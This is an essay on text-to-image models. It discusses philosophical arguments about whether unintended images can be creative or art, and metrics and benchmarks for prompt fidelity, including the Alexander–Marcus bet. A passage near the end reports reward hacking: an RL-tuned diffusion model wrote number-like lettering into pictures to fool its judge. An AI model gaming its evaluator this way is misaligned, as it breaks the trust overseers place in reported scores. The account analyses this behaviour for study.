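### Distorted hands

In *The Possibilities of the Incoherent*, Balbontín (2023) questions whether a malformed hand has to be an error. She uploaded photographs of hands with conditions such as arthritis or fused fingers to DreamStudio, a website for using Stability AI's image model, and had it generate new versions. She began without text, then added prompts such as "healthy hand" and "hand with five fingers" after about ten versions of each photograph. She expected the model to correct the deformities, but it mostly removed wrinkles and other signs of age, and in some pictures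 it changed the number of fingers or bent them at joints that don't exist.

Balbontín concludes that correct anatomy was a human expectation and that the machine was right on its own terms. She has a point about the versions without text, since a photograph of an arthritic hand isn't a request for a healthy one. But if someone types "hand with five fingers", a hand with six doesn't match the request, whatever we think of medical norms. She also writes that the machine evaluates these images well, but a plain diffusion model doesn't score its finished pictures.

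Arielli gives a distorted hand as an example of something a user might mask and have the system redraw. But an artist might prompt for "a pianist's hands", get an image showing a seven-fingered hand, and keep it because it suits her exhibition about practising too much. The image still doesn't match what people ordinarily mean by "hands", but nothing has gone wrong with her exhibition. She hadn't intended the extra fingers, so they are a lucky result rather than something she succeeded in getting.

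If she then decides to make a series and asks for "a hand with seven fingers", a picture of an anatomically perfect hand, with five, would no longer match the prompt.

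## Can images made without intention be creative work or art?

The artist who kept the seven-fingered hand got a picture that was new and suited her exhibition, though nobody had intended the extra fingers. Psychologists usually define creativity by such results. Under their standard definition, something is creative if it is original and effective, meaning useful or valuable for some purpose. The philosopher Margaret Boden adds that it must be surprising. Neither definition mentions how the thing was made, so the picture could meet both.

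Many philosophers think that how an image came about matters a great deal. In *Creativity Reconsidered*, Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026) use "intentional agency condition" for the view that only someone who acts on consciously represented and desired goals can be creative. They reject the condition but set out the case for it fully.

### Spilled paint, sunsets and praise

The best-known argument comes from the philosopher Berys Gaut, who imagines someone accidentally knocking over some paints in a studio. The paints spill onto a canvas and happen to make a beautiful and original painting. Gaut denies that this person was creative, because the painting was purely a product of luck. But he accepts that a painter who notices a promising splash and builds on it is using chance skilfully and can be creative.

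Elliot Paul and Dustin Stokes argue that creativity requires agency. They think that if someone said "This sunset is creative", we would take her to be talking nonsense, because no agency went into the sunset. They also point out that people tend to defend calling something creative by describing how somebody made it. Finally, they argue that to call someone creative is to praise her, and that praise makes sense only for those who are responsible for what they do.

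In *Computer creativity is a matter of agency* (2021), Stokes and Paul apply this to some early text-to-image pictures. They introduce an up-and-coming visual artist who takes requests from fans, such as "a calm still life in ethereal blue", then reveal that the artist is a computer program. They expect readers to still find the pictures serene or arresting, but to become reluctant to call the program creative.

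The paint story Gaut uses seems to show that pure luck isn't creativity, but it doesn't prove that creativity requires intention, since intention may not be the only alternative to luck. The sunset example has a similar weakness, because a sunset lacks many things besides intention. The argument from praise comes closest to showing that intention is required, provided that "creative" always implies that somebody deserves credit.

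An older objection to creative computers is that they only follow rules. Thomson-Jones (2026), in *Rule-Bound Creativity and the Art of Artificial Intelligence*, replies that following rules doesn't by itself prevent creativity, because some traditional art is both creative and rule-bound. (Mondrian, for example, kept to a few colours and right angles.) But she argues that such work is creative only when an agent is behind it. She accepts that generative systems make new things and can seem to have agency, but thinks their rules only model certain functions of agency and can't produce agency itself.

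Whether a simulation of something is also a real instance of it depends on what is being simulated. A simulated storm doesn't get anybody wet, but a simulated pocket calculator does add. If agency requires conscious goals, an image model may well only simulate it. If agency only requires steering towards an end, simulated agency is real agency, just as a simulated thermostat would keep a room at 20 degrees once somebody wired it to the heater. Thomson-Jones's conclusion therefore depends on which kind of agency creativity needs.

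### A goal in place of an intention

In *Creativity, Agency, and AI*, Helliwell (2025) argues that creativity requires agency but not intentional action. She thinks a minimal teleological account of agency satisfies the reasons philosophers give for including agency in creativity. On this account, an agent has to act towards an end but needn't have mental states such as intentions.

This account can explain why the spilled paint wasn't creative. The person in the studio had a goal, perhaps to reach the door, but it had nothing to do with the canvas, and nothing steered the paint as it fell. Helliwell can therefore agree with Gaut about the spill without appealing to a lack of intention.

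A run of an image model does steer, but its most plausible goal, a likely picture given the prompt, is an odd one for a creative process. Suppose the five tigers come back standing so that their stripes line up with the birch trunks, and a viewer at first sees only forest. Although the run was steering towards a likely picture, this arrangement may owe a good deal to the random start. In that respect the run resembles the person heading for the door, who was also pursuing a goal when something good happened by chance. Helliwell could fairly reply that the steering made the stripes and trunks convincing enough to confuse the viewer, and that Gaut himself allows some luck. Even so, the best thing about the picture would still be partly due to chance.

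Gaut has a further requirement, which he calls flair. In *Can AI Create with flair?*, Helliwell explains that he arrives at it by ruling out three kinds of process in addition to accidents:

- mechanically searching through the available combinations, as Charles Goodyear did when he mixed rubber with one material after another;
- following exact rules, as in painting by numbers;
- working without any ability to judge the result, as with chimpanzees that go on adding paint until a trainer takes the picture away.

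So a creative process needs a purpose, some understanding or skill, some judgement, and an ability to evaluate the work. Gaut doubts that computers understand anything, and counts this as a reason to deny that they are creative. Helliwell replies that skill can take the place of understanding. Gaut describes a skill as an ability that not everyone has, that counts as an accomplishment, and that one can learn and practise. Helliwell argues that image generation can meet this description, since only some systems do it well and they become good at it through training. It is also possible to have a skill without understanding it, as with great athletes who don't make good coaches.

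Her case is weaker on evaluation. Her main example is the generative adversarial network, an older design in which one network makes pictures and a second learns to distinguish them from the training images. The second network's scores are used to improve the first, but this evaluation happens during training. A plain diffusion run includes no such evaluation, so it is closer to the chimpanzee whose trainer decides when to stop. An image system that checks its drafts can determine when to stop without outside help, but it mostly checks whether the picture matches the request, not whether the picture is good.

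### Neither intended nor accidental

In *Creativity, Imagination, and Artificial Intelligence*, Langland-Hassan uses a guitar to illustrate how a result can be neither intended nor accidental. If someone has tuned the guitar to an open chord, the strings harmonise when anyone strums them. The harmony is no accident, even if the person strumming didn't intend it. He argues that training tunes a neural network in a similar way, by adjusting millions of numbers, so its output is no accident even if nothing in the network intended it.

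Langland-Hassan thinks people are often creative in this way too. The songwriter Neil Young says he stops as soon as he notices he is trying to think, and starts again when an idea comes without his trying. Paul Simon deliberately avoids thinking about what a song should say. On Langland-Hassan's account, experience and genetics have tuned these musicians, and their songs can express that tuning without being products of intention.

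Unlike the tigers among the birches, the spilled paint had no such tuning. Nobody had adjusted the pots so that whatever spilled would make a good composition, and no earlier paintings had shaped the way the paint fell.

Tuning can't be enough for creativity. A cat that jumps on the guitar will produce a pleasant chord, but nobody would call the guitar creative. Langland-Hassan doesn't have to call it creative either, because he also requires the product to be valuable, surprising and new to whatever made it.

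Langland-Hassan's musicians are weaker evidence than they first appear. Young sits down to write, recognises when an idea has run out, and stops. He may not intend a particular melody before it comes to him, but he does intend to write a song, and he decides what to do with the ideas. Someone who thinks creativity requires intention could accept those intentions as enough. Still, Langland-Hassan shows that a creative person needn't have the result in mind beforehand, so we can't dismiss an image model just because nothing in it planned the picture.

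### The ability to do it again

Pearson and colleagues like the idea of tuning but think it is incomplete. They wouldn't call a machine creative if it made one fine painting and then broke down, or if it expressed its tuning in the same picture for ever. They define creativity as an ability that depends on a system's internal organisation. The system must be able to produce new and valuable things on many occasions, not merely at random, and its organisation must be the main cause of the work in question.

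Since we can't usually inspect the organisation, we infer it from evidence. Repeated success is good evidence, and so is the ability to adapt when something goes wrong. Intention is also evidence, because luck is an unlikely explanation when a painter says what she will do, does it, and can explain afterwards how. But Pearson and colleagues don't think any one sign is necessary. Emily Brontë published only one novel, yet we know she planned it and worked through its difficulties, so we can be confident she could have written another.

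The person who spilled the paint almost certainly couldn't do it again. Even if she were a gifted painter who could, her ability wouldn't have caused this painting, so the account would still give the right answer.

The definition above works less well for snowflakes. Langland-Hassan quotes Stokes and Paul, who note that snowflakes are intricate and new although nobody thinks that water is creative. A cloud produces new and beautiful snowflakes in enormous numbers, and the process isn't random in the way that a monkey's typing is, so the cloud seems to count as creative. Pearson and colleagues mention goals, and they could exclude the cloud by insisting that a creative system must have them. However, they explain "goal-directed" simply as "non-random", so they would need a stricter account of goals. They could instead accept that the cloud is creative, since they are willing to call evolution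 creative, but then it is hard to see what is wrong with "This sunset is creative".

They also overstate a point about machines when they write that people's input continually changes the weights of many generative systems, so the same prompt will almost never produce the same output twice. In an image model, the variety comes mostly from the random starting point. The overstatement doesn't weaken their argument much, because a stable ability can use random material.

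Their argument about praise is more persuasive. They suggest that calling a system "creative" expresses approval of its ability to produce good new things. When the system is a person, this approval usually becomes praise, but we can approve of a machine's ability without implying that the machine deserves anything. The word therefore means less when applied to an image model than to an illustrator.

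### New features without a creative maker

Claire Anscomb accepts that a machine's pictures needn't be accidents, but denies that this makes the machine creative. Her main example in *Creating Art with AI* is AICAN, a system that Ahmed Elgammal and his colleagues trained on 80,000 images from five centuries of Western art. AICAN is a variant of the adversarial design in which the picture-making network gets two signals. One rewards it when the judging network classifies the picture as art, and the other penalises it when the picture is easy to classify as an established style. Together they push the network towards pictures that look like art but not like any particular school.

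Viewers thought a human artist had made AICAN's pictures in 75% of cases, compared with 85% for a set of real abstract expressionist works. Elgammal gives AICAN sole credit when he exhibits its pictures.

Anscomb thinks this is too generous. Following Gaut, she holds that a creative agent has to use knowledge of how to get a valuable result and evaluate what it is making. Elgammal and his colleagues, not AICAN, decided that its pictures should depart from known styles without straying too far from art. But nobody chose the exact shapes and colours, and AICAN didn't produce them at random. She concludes that AICAN deserves some credit for the formal features it generates non-accidentally, while people supply the meaning. The spilled paint wouldn't deserve even partial credit, because its shapes are accidental.

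How much credit a system deserves depends on what makes art valuable. AICAN contributes a large share of a work's value if only aesthetic qualities such as beauty matter, but a smaller share if the work's ideas and its place in history also matter. Anscomb describes a short film by Anna Ridler, who made 200 ink drawings from stills of a 1929 film of *The Fall of the House of Usher*, trained a model on them and arranged the results. Her film's shadowy look owes a lot to the model, but its reflections on memory and technology are Ridler's.

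Langland-Hassan compares systems that follow other people's reasons to artists who work for patrons and editors. The comparison may make it seem unfair to disqualify these systems, but a commissioned illustrator also has her own reasons for taking the job and can turn it down.

For a plain image model, Anscomb's description seems the most accurate. Her critics could accept nearly all of it, since they agree that the model has a real part in producing the picture and may lack any intention. The remaining disagreement is about whether such production should be called "creative", which depends largely on whether the word has to imply credit.

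### What people call creative

Gaut, Paul and Stokes rely on intuitions about how people talk, so Pearson and colleagues looked for evidence of how people talk in print and online. They searched Google's digitised books and a collection of online news for the phrase "creative AI", and compared it with "creative musician", "creative painter" and "creative engineer". Use of "creative AI" rises sharply in the books from about 2017, and has also risen recently in the news.

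Pearson and colleagues present data only up to 2022, which can't show how people talk now that image models are common. They also admit that the phrase may occur in sentences denying that creative AI is possible, or in neutral discussion. It may often just mean AI for creative work, as "creative software" means software for creative work. The counts are weak evidence that people now think of machines as creative.

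For *Creative Agents* (2023), Moruzzi surveyed 161 people in July 2021. They read short descriptions in which a human, an AI system or a team of both painted a picture or discovered a vaccine. In both stories, respondents rated AI systems significantly lower than humans for agency and creativity. The more agency they attributed to a maker, the more creative they tended to think it was. When an AI system worked with a person, most respondents called the system a tool.

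This fits the intentional agency condition, but a correlation doesn't show that people judge agency first and creativity afterwards. They might start from a low opinion of machines and rate them low on both. Moruzzi warns that she did the survey before the surge of interest in generative AI, and that the results might differ today.

People may also accept a machine's picture as art without accepting the machine as an artist. Anscomb quotes a 2021 study by Mikalonytė and Kneer, who found that people were about as willing to call a robot's paintings art as a human's, but didn't regard the robots as artists. Mikalonytė and Kneer put this down to people's reluctance to attribute mental states to robots.

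Unlike these studies, *Stable Diffusion Models Reveal a Persisting Human–AI Gap in Visual Creativity* (Rondini, Alvarez‐Martin and colleagues, 2026, in Advanced Science) examined whether the pictures themselves are any good. The researchers gave 12 abstract shapes to 27 visual artists and 26 non-artists. Each person imagined what a shape could become, listed the ideas and drew one of them. According to the study's 2025 preprint, participants had 45 seconds to imagine and up to two minutes to draw, and the experimenters never mentioned creativity.

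The researchers then gave the same shapes to the image model SDXL, which they had further trained on the participants' drawings. In one condition they added a participant's idea to the basic prompt, and in the other they used the basic prompt alone. Then 255 people rated about 1,000 pictures without knowing where they came from. Each person scored 120 pictures for liking, vividness, originality, aesthetics and curiosity. The researchers combined these ratings into a single creativity score.

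The artists' drawings came out on top. The table gives the estimated distance of the other groups below them, from the researchers' statistical model:

| Source of the pictures | Distance below the artists |
|---|---|
| People who weren't artists | 0.35 |
| SDXL with a human idea | 0.43 |
| SDXL without a human idea | 0.83 |

All the differences between groups were statistically significant except the one between the non-artists and SDXL with a human idea, which narrowly missed the usual threshold. Even so, the non-artists scored significantly higher than that SDXL group for originality, aesthetics and curiosity.

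Rondini told Nautilus that when the models are left to themselves, "there's really no autonomous imagination process that's taking place". The results don't fully support that claim. A concrete idea improved the pictures a great deal, but every idea in the study came from a person. Rondini and colleagues didn't test ideas from a language model or a random line in a novel, so we can't tell whether the human source made the difference. Unlike many current image systems, SDXL has no language model to generate ideas. When Langland-Hassan wanted an interesting picture in late 2023, he had GPT-4 write the prompt and then gave it to Midjourney.

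The raters also saw only finished pictures and might have given Gaut's spilled painting a very high score, so we can't use their scores to determine whether creativity requires intention.

### Art without an artist's intention

A mathematical proof can be creative without being art, and a painter's fortieth harbour scene can be art without containing a new idea. Whether an image model is creative is therefore a separate question from whether its pictures are art.

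In *There's no such thing as AI art*, Matravers argues that a painting made without intention isn't art at all, even if it looks as good as one made by a human artist. He expects that if an AI system were asked for a painting in the style of Titian, moderately expert judges would rank it about as highly as a real Titian. But he argues that art connects us to another mind that deliberately created a meaning, and that an AI system has nothing at stake in its decisions, as a human artist does. It can produce beautiful objects, but they lack the meaning that people look for in art.

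Langland-Hassan is much more sympathetic to machine creativity but has a related worry. People are interested in what a work expresses about the individual who made it, and a model trained on nearly every picture on the internet may have no distinctive point of view. He thinks models trained on small, carefully chosen collections might give a stronger impression of one.

Most pictures from image models do involve a person, though, and Vlaad (2026) builds on that in *Art, Authorship, and Artificial Intelligence*. Vlaad is answering Ted Nannicelli, who argues that the pictures people casually make with image products aren't art. Nannicelli compares the products to Polaroid cameras, which were designed for capturing memories and require little more than pressing a button. Vlaad replies that Andy Warhol exhibited Polaroids, that many users of image products call themselves AI artists, and that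 even a user who types one short prompt has chosen the words and decided whether to keep the result.

Nannicelli also compares these pictures to nature, which he thinks we enjoy only for how it looks. Vlaad's counterexample is a picture that circulated online with the prompt "9/11 gender reveal". Anyone who reads the prompt can take the picture as a tasteless joke, or as a satire on the extravagant parties where expectant parents announce their baby's sex. So the picture's history affects how we understand it, which is hard to explain if we respond only to shapes and colours.

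Vlaad concludes that such pictures are better described as bad art than as non-art. Vlaad thinks a work's history contributes to the work as a whole, so lazy prompting and ignorance of the medium can make the whole worse. The badness doesn't come from failing to achieve what the user intended, since someone who asks for Batman fighting Godzilla may get exactly that. Bad art in this sense differs from Mag Uidhir's failed art, which isn't art.

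As evidence, Vlaad points out that people tend to rate pictures lower when they learn that AI made them. People who learn that a pattern of rocks formed naturally don't seem to enjoy it any less, so if they thought of AI pictures as they think of nature, their ratings shouldn't drop either. Vlaad grants that bias against AI could also explain the lower ratings. The ratings may also reflect disappointment. Someone might be disappointed to learn that a moving letter came from a mail-merge program without concluding that the letter was bad literature.

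Matravers and Vlaad disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Vlaad defends these pictures as art because the user has an intention, which doesn't support the idea that art can exist without anyone intending it. Suppose a user types "six tigers in the snow", gets five, and exhibits the picture as *Six Tigers*, a work about tigers disappearing. Even if the model intended nothing, the user has given the missing tiger a meaning.

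The harder case is a program that picks words from a dictionary, turns them into prompts and posts the pictures on a website no one looks after. Somebody set it running, but nobody chose the words or decided which pictures to keep. Vlaad's reply to Nannicelli doesn't cover these pictures, and Matravers would say they aren't art. If a visitor printed one and hung it in a gallery, there would at least be an intention to discuss. The same would be true if the person who knocked over Gaut's paints took the canvas home, decided which way up it went and put it on the wall.

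## How should a model be judged that scores well and still gets images wrong?

A developer comparing two image models may have thousands of pictures to judge, and usually relies on scores instead of looking at each one. There are four common kinds of score, and a picture of five well-drawn tigers can do well on three of them even if the prompt asked for six tigers.

### Four ways to score pictures

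The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, dates from 2017 and measures how realistic a model's pictures are as a group. A program runs a large set of real pictures and a large set of generated ones through an image classifier, and records a list of numbers for each picture from one of the classifier's last layers. The score compares the statistics of the two sets:

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

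Here μ_r and μ_g are the average lists for the real and generated pictures, so the first part is the squared distance between them. Σ_r and Σ_g are the corresponding covariance tables, which record how widely each number varies and which numbers rise and fall together. Tr is the sum down a table's diagonal, and the second part is zero when the two tables match. A lower FID is better.

If the classifier gave only one number per picture, say for furriness, the formula would be the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the spreads. With averages of 0.5 and 0.6 and spreads of 0.2 and 0.1, the result is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02.

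The FID formula doesn't include the prompt. Suppose users ask a model for five tigers a thousand times and for six tigers a thousand times, and it always draws the other number. Every picture is wrong, but the set contains a thousand pictures of five tigers and a thousand of six, so its FID can be as good as a perfect model's.

CLIPScore, from 2021, does use the prompt. It relies on CLIP, a pair of networks that turn pictures and captions into lists of numbers. CLIP's developers trained it to give a picture and its own caption similar lists. The score is

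CLIPScore = 2.5 · max(cos(v, c), 0)

where v is the list for the picture and c is the list for the prompt. The cosine, cos, is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated, and the 2.5 only stretches the scale. To invent some numbers, suppose the cosine is 0.32 for a picture of six tigers in the snow and 0.31 for a picture of five. The scores are then 0.80 and 0.775, and a change in the background could easily make a bigger difference than that.

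According to *GenAI-Bench* (2024), CLIP can't reliably process prompts that combine several elements, because it encodes them as a "bag of words". For example, "a tiger chasing a lion" and "a lion chasing a tiger" contain the same words, and "a bicycle with no wheels" contains the word "wheels".

Human votes are the third kind of score. On websites known as arenas, people see two pictures side by side and choose one. Each model has a rating R, and in the usual version the difference between two ratings gives the chance that voters will prefer model A to model B:

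P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A 100-point lead means that model A should win about 64% of the time. Some voters will count the tigers, but many won't, and if both pictures wrongly show five, one of them still wins. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) points out that these votes are expensive and don't show where a model falls short.

The fourth kind breaks the prompt into questions. In one method, TIFA, a language model writes the questions, another model answers them from the picture, and the score is the share of answers that match the prompt. Our picture passes "Are there tigers?" and "Is there snow?" and fails "Are there six tigers?", so it scores 2/3. Another method, VQAScore, uses a single question, "Does this image show six tigers in the snow?", and the score is the probability the answering model gives to "Yes".

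*GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) combines the two methods in Soft-TIFA, which averages the probabilities of the right answers. Suppose a prompt asks for six tigers in snow and the image shows five. If the probabilities are 0.99 for tigers, 0.98 for snow and 0.05 for six, the ordinary average is 0.67. The geometric mean, which multiplies the three and takes the cube root, is 0.36. Under a strict rule, where one wrong element fails the whole picture, the score is 0. Question-based tests can therefore give the same image very different scores, depending on how they combine the answers.

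### The first tests of DALL-E 2

OpenAI's DALL-E 2 impressed people in 2022 with pictures of things nobody had photographed. But the psychologists Colin Conwell and Tomer Ullman found that year that it couldn't reliably match prompts about how things relate to each other. It even had trouble drawing a red cube on top of a blue cube.

In *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022) gave the model fourteen deliberately difficult prompts and looked at ten pictures for each. Five of the prompts produced at least one picture that was entirely right, but none produced ten.

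Those two results use different standards. A model that gets a prompt right in 30% of runs has a 97% chance of producing at least one right picture in ten, but about six chances in a million of getting all ten right. Requiring one right picture suits a user who can pick from a batch, while requiring all ten suits a user who has to rely on every picture.

### When the test falls behind the models

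Later researchers wanted tests that a program could mark. *GenEval*, from 2023, marks pictures with an object detector, a network that finds objects in a picture and draws boxes around them. Its 553 prompts cover objects, colours, positions and numbers from two to four, so it doesn't test whether a model can draw six tigers. When it came out, its verdicts matched people's on 83% of pictures, and on 91% of those where the people all agreed.

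Kamath and colleagues checked whether this was still true. They had three people judge each picture from eight image models, and collected 23,226 judgements. These are some of the scores for the original prompts, before any rewriting:

| Model | GenEval's score | Score from people |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| SDXL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
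| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

GenEval's scores are close to human ratings for the two oldest models, but 17.7 points below them for Gemini. GenEval also puts Qwen-Image six points ahead of Gemini, whereas people put Gemini slightly ahead. These errors matter because, as Kamath and colleagues note, papers often announce gains of two or three points.

They call the problem benchmark drift. GenEval's detector was trained on photographs in which dining tables mostly appear from above, with chairs or people around them. When a newer image model drew a table differently, the detector missed it. GenEval's rule for positions can also reject correct images, because it counts too much overlap as an error, and a suitcase correctly drawn under a table overlaps with it.

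*EPIC* (2026) reports similar mistakes. GPT-5.5 rechecked images that GenEval's program had marked wrong and rated some of them correct, including some that tested counting and position. This is only one model's check of another's marking, but the result agrees with the human study.

Human raters gave Gemini's images a score of 96.7% on GenEval when a language model had first expanded the prompts. The test therefore leaves little room to tell good models apart, and some of the remaining "failures" are errors by GenEval's object detector. GenEval also doesn't test negation, so a model could get full marks and still draw wheels when a prompt asks for a bicycle without them.

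### Recent results

Kamath and colleagues replaced the earlier test with 800 harder prompts, such as "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows". Each prompt contains three to ten elements, with object counts of up to seven. They had people check half of the test, spread over the same eight models. With rewritten prompts, Qwen-Image did best, getting 85.3% of individual elements right but only 35.8% of whole prompts.

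Much of the gap between the two figures arises because small chances of error add up. If each element had an independent 85.3% chance of being right, a model would get three elements right together 62% of the time and ten elements 20% of the time. Averaged over prompts of every length in the test, that comes to 38%. But the errors weren't spread evenly. Qwen-Image drew the right objects 99% of the time but put them in the right positions only 60% of the time, and the leading models also had trouble with counting and with verbs such as "chasing".

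Soft-TIFA agrees fairly well with people on this test. Given one right and one wrong picture, it scores the right one higher 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for TIFA. It is worse at measuring how often a model is right. Its strictest version scores Gemini at 44.6% on the original prompts, while people scored it at 31.0%.

Question-based tests can drift as well. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, the 2024 paper that introduced VQAScore, checked it against 15,810 human ratings of pictures and videos from ten models and found good agreement. Kamath and colleagues then tried three answering models of different ages. With VQAScore, each model's scores matched human judgments less closely for pictures from image models released after it. Soft-TIFA drifted less, though the researchers don't promise that this will last.

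Hu and colleagues looked for prompts at the limit of what models can do. Their 801 prompts include a compass on a boat whose needle points at the setting sun, and 23 dice that add up to 131. For the harder questions, a program draws boxes or lines on the picture, checks that they are in the right place, and counts or measures them with ordinary code. On 117 such questions, the judging model's answers matched people's 68.4% of the time when it had only the picture, and 91.5% of the time when it also had the boxes and lines.

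The table gives the share of tasks on which a picture met every requirement, and a mark out of ten for looks from another model, GPT-4.1:

| Model | Every requirement met | Looks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 14.9% | 5.51 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 15.1% | 4.62 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 23.9% | 5.08 |
| GPT-6 Astra, drawing by writing code | 40.5% | 4.61 |

Hu and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra, which isn't an image model, write a web page whose code draws the picture. The pictures were more accurate than any image model's but plainer than those of the best-looking ones. Arena votes correlate fairly closely with accuracy across the models they compared, with exceptions. Nano Banana Pro, the most accurate image model in their test, is only in the middle of the arena rankings.

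Hu and colleagues chose hard prompts, so these low percentages don't show how often a model gets an ordinary request wrong. GPT-Image-2 gets 10.2% on their test, but they cite a score of 74.6% for it on GenExam, a test based on school and university subjects. They also leave out pictures where the program can't place its boxes, which happens more often with weaker models. If most of those pictures are wrong, the weaker models' scores are too high.

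### A judge that could read

Tests like these can also provide the reward in reward tuning, where training makes high-scoring pictures more likely. Black, Janner and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 this way in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023). To reward prompt fidelity, they used another model, LLaVA, to describe each picture and a program to score how closely the description matched the prompt.

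The tuning often worked. Before it, the model never successfully drew a dolphin riding a bike, and afterwards it could draw much more convincing pictures of animals doing such things. But when the prompts specified how many animals to draw, the tuned model began to write the number into the picture. One example has "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles.

Black and colleagues report this as an example in an appendix and don't say how often it happened. They explain it as a typographic attack, in which writing in a picture misleads a model about what the picture shows. The lettering here only loosely resembles the words "six turtles".

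Tuning a model to score well on a good measure can make the measure unreliable. Suppose that before tuning, a model draws six turtles in 20% of runs, and in 1% it draws the wrong number and writes something like "six turtles" on the picture. The judge, which is bad at counting, rewards 60% of the correct pictures, 95% of the captioned ones, and nothing else. Of the rewarded pictures, 93% show six turtles, so the reward looks like a good measure of counting. But a captioned picture is more likely to be rewarded than a correct one, so tuning makes captioned pictures more common relative to correct ones. If tuning goes on long enough, they may make up most of the output. Economists call the general version of this Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

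Black and colleagues write that the training method "exploited" weaknesses in the judge. This needn't mean that anything in the model intended to fool LLaVA or even represented it. Pictures with lettering scored well, so training made them more likely. If the tuned model's runs had a goal, in the sense of pursuing whatever earned high scores, that goal wasn't to draw six turtles, and the picture of eight was a success by the judge's standard.

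They also rewarded a model for pictures with large file sizes, and it eventually produced pure noise. They tuned another on a few prompts, including "four wolves in the park", and its scores for that prompt began to fall with a second judge that wasn't used in the tuning. They know of no general way to prevent this, and stopped the training before the pictures deteriorated. A second judge can give a useful warning, but it can't help much if it shares the first judge's weakness.

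*UniEvo-VL* (2026), a recent counterpart, trains image models on prompts in GenEval's format. To guard against gains that apply only to GenEval, it also tests them on GenEval 2 and keeps GenEval's test prompts out of the training set. It doesn't report anything like the turtles. A model that never trains on the test prompts can still learn the biases of the method used to score its images. If someone tuned a model using scores from GenEval's old detector, training might well favour dining tables seen from above with chairs around them, even when a prompt asked only for a dining table.

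### A bet about five prompts

People who agree about which pictures are right can still disagree about what the results show. In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader $100 that within three years image models would master compositionality, the ability to combine elements as a prompt describes. He describes the bet in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*.

The bet had five prompts, including "an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick" and a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail. A model would make ten pictures for each. Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was right in every detail.

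| Pictures from | Model | Prompts passed | Who graded them |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Best available | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander |

The bet was harder to grade than its terms suggest. Alexander claimed victory in September 2022, but graders at Surge AI, a data-labelling company, thought the basketball was more orange than red and the llama's bell wasn't clearly a bell. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gives Imagen 3 four out of five, whereas Alexander gave it three for pictures from about the same time. In 2025 the agreed judge, the writer Gwern, accepted a ball as red after allowing for the picture's yellow tint, and said Alexander had clearly won.

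In *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, Edwin Chen (2024) summed up an earlier round by saying that a picture was beautiful but had not captured his prompt.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agrees that Alexander won but denies that GPT-4o had mastered compositionality. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, he objects that the prompts had been public for three years, so they or similar ones could have been in the training data. He then asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. GPT-4o failed four times in a row. In the first picture, the man had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel.

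Marcus made a related complaint in 2022 in *Form, function, and the giant gulf between drawing a picture and understanding the world*, where he asked separately whether a system makes good pictures, whether they match the prompt, and whether it understands the world they show. He thought impossible requests were a poor test, because there is no fact about what the picture should look like and a defender can always say that the system "wanted" something surreal. So he gave Stable Diffusion prompts with clearer answers, such as "Sketch a bicycle and label the parts that roll on the ground". It did badly on these and on a request for a white bicycle with no wheels.

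Marcus has kept returning to bicycles. In *ChatGPT's “powerful new image engine”*, he described a labelled bicycle diagram made by the image engine OpenAI released in 2026. The diagram looked impressive, but it labelled the large rear gear as the rear brake, and the label for a spoke pointed at blank space. He infers that the system doesn't understand how the parts work. Even with a few wrong labels, the diagram is much better than the results of 2022.

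Ernest Davis, a computer scientist and frequent co-author of Marcus's, tested GPT-4o more systematically in *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025). He repeated seventeen of his own earlier tests, allowing three tries at each. He had first run them on DALL-E 2 in 2022, so he hadn't chosen them to make the newer model fail.

Alexander and Marcus judge much the same record by different standards. The bet required at least one correct picture in ten tries for most of the prompts on a short list. A model that gets a prompt right in 7% of runs still has a 52% chance of passing that prompt. GPT-4o did much better than this, since Alexander says its pictures were right on the first try. Marcus requires a general ability that carries over to new prompts, and a single counterexample can show that an ability isn't perfect.

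Neither Marcus's examples nor Alexander's show how often the models are right. Marcus looked for prompts that would fail, so his examples show that such prompts exist and are easy to find, but not how common they are. Alexander's prompts weren't a random sample either. The larger tests are better evidence, and they partly support both views. By late 2025, the best models drew most single elements correctly but got most long combinations wrong.

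The cause is also disputed. In *My Bet*, Alexander describes a pattern in which critics pick a task that supposedly needs real intelligence, a bigger model does it, and the critics pick a harder one. He thinks the difference between matching patterns and understanding is one of degree. He concedes that GPT-4o couldn't quite draw a newspaper-reading fox with a raven, a key, a basketball and lipstick, and compares the model to a person who hears a long request once and tries to remember it all. He expected models to improve once they could draw a part, check the prompt and continue. The checking loops of 2026 work somewhat like that and solve more prompts.

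Marcus and Davis suggest in *Don't ride this bike* that connecting language reliably with the visual world may require new approaches to learning language. Marcus also predicted in 2025 that failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027 because of limits inherent in language models. GenOlympiad's results so far are consistent with failures remaining easy to find, but his explanation looks doubtful because adding a language model helped a great deal.

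### What a model can do and what it does

Hu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, rewrite their prompts before passing them to GPT-Image-2.5. The image model's strict score rose from 14.9% to 33.0% with no change to its weights. So the first score underestimated what the model could draw, though it correctly measured how well the model drew from the original wording.

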